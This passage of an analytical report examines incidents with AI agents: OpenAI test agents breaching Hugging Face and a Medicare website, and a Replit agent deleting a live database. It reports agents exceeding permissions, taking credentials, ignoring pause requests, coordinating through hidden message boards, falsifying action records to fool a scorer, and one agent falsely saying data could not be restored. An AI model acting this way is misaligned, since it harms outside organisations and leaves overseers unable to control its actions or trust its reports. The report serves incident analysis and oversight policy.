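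Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. Others looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR judged that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But agents also sometimes blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

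The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 96 of the records that METR examined, or about 7%, show an action other than the one the agent carried out. The falsified entries that METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer, not the staff. But METR could not rule out that it had missed larger falsifications. Anyone who monitors agents relies on these records, and the 1980 report on audit trails ranked insiders who can change such records as the hardest to detect.

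### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found a way to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the security alerts did not know how important the messages were.

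On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents put so much load on the store that it failed on 4 July. The next day, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, removed the agents' logins and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the following day the agents had found another flaw and built a new message board.

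OpenAI had repaired the software without dealing with what the agents were trying to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and not resumed it until it understood the agents' behaviour, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened. Similarly, employers in CERT's sabotage cases noticed an employee's worrying behaviour but did not find the hidden account.

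The delay also left OpenAI's own systems exposed. After Hugging Face cut the agents off, they turned to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI had let agents use unauthorised internet access, on and off, for almost eight weeks before it connected them with the attack.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. It had not applied them to this test. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for.

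### Ninety-seven days from the Medicare breach to the public announcement

The agent that got into the Medicare website had a harmless task. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. It was an experimental model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

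Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the government agency Services Australia, and found a flaw that let it run commands there. It retrieved internal files and created a new file. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

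OpenAI said the agent did not reach anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that the website holds totals and averages, and that officials said it is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. This separation limited reach (V) without anyone having to notice the agent. If the same server had held patients' files, the agent might have been able to copy many of them within an hour.

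Most of the dates in the table come from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
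| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |

OpenAI recorded the breach only after more than half of the 97 days leading up to the public announcement had passed. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review older tests. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the government took 14 more to tell the public. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and now thought it better to report early with partial information.

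OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have been faster.

This agent seems to have finished within about an hour, so the long delay did not increase what it took. But the flaw was still there in September, so anyone else could have used it for 12 weeks. An email on 12 August would have let the agency close it about four weeks sooner.

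The email also seems to have been wrong about what the agent took. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the model did retrieve credentials. If Services Australia relied on the email, it would have had less reason to change them.

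OpenAI's review found activity at other Australian agencies. For example, agents used an exposed key to query a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved settings and survey totals. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI later added a New South Wales website about the history of fires to its findings. OpenAI says none of these cases involved individual medical or criminal records.

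### A coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent could write code, run commands and change the app's live database. Lemkin told it not to make any more changes without his permission. It deleted the database anyway, including records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

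The agent disobeyed an instruction, but its permissions allowed it to delete the data, so this was misuse of granted access, like the accounts clerk's fake invoices. Unlike the Akhter case, this one involved no grievance. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had panicked. A language model can produce such a sentence whatever caused the deletion, so the reply is poor evidence of a motive.

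The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have re-entered 2,400 records by hand, which would have taken about 200 hours at five minutes each. The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. After an agent's mistake, testing the backups is safer than asking the agent about them.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said that such a deletion should never be possible. The company announced that it would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Unlike telling the agent to be careful, separating the databases lowers V, because an agent that deletes the wrong table destroys only test data.

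The main evidence for this case is public posts by Lemkin and Masad, so it is less well documented than the other two. But it is probably closer to what an ordinary company should expect, because it took only one agent doing a routine job with more permission than the job required.

### Comparing reach, rate and window

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Sandboxes and a software store | Internet research | The app's code and live database |
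| What the agents exceeded | OpenAI's isolation and Hugging Face's access controls | The website's access controls | An instruction to change nothing |
| Number of agents | About 700 | One | One |
| Reach (V) | 41 servers, private code and wider administrator-level access | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | One live database |
| Rate (r) | From one server to several groups in under 13 hours | Access and copying within about an hour | The whole database at once |
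| Window (T) | About two days on Hugging Face's servers | About an hour, though nobody stopped the agent | Too short for anyone to intervene |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI six days later | OpenAI, about eight weeks later | The customer |
| Main limit on the damage | Hugging Face's response | Patients' records were on other systems | The database could be restored |

Fast detection made a difference only at Hugging Face, where the agents needed days to get through many systems. The people running the agents took days to notice, as in AISI's tests on the live internet. The Medicare agent had finished long before anyone looked, and Lemkin could not have stopped a deletion that took only a moment. In both cases, the protection that worked had been set up beforehand.

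Having many agents mattered when the target was difficult. They could search many places at once and share what they found, so hundreds of agents could use a single exposed login. More agents would not have increased the loss at Replit, because one agent could already destroy everything it had access to.

In all three cases, the agents' goals also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A saboteur with the same administrator-level access might have deleted datasets or added malicious code to models that other people download. The actual losses are therefore a poor estimate of the maximum damage such agents could do.

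### What outsiders can't check

Nearly everything publicly known about the Medicare breach, and about the agents' side of the Hugging Face attack, comes from OpenAI's records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI has not always volunteered information about such incidents. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. The company accepts that it should be more open about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more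 transparency*, 2026).

METR's investigation is the best outside check so far, but OpenAI decided what it covered. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not question the research model that led the attack. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

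Early statements about an incident can be wrong without anyone lying, as the claim about credentials may have been. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that companies should date their corrections so that readers can see what the companies knew at each point.

The number of incidents is even less certain than the details. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. In October it was spending over $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, covering billions of runs. If one run in 10 million harmed an outside organisation, a billion runs would produce 100 cases. The number of organisations notified could therefore reflect a very low rate of harm, an incomplete search or both.

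Comparing developers is difficult because one that kept few records and never reviewed them would find no incidents, even if some had occurred. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar cases involving the country's government websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

METR wants developers to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. The Australian government is considering a law that would make reporting compulsory, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. In the Medicare case, such a law could have cut most of the 29 days OpenAI waited before sending its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that unless it also required developers to check what their agents had done.
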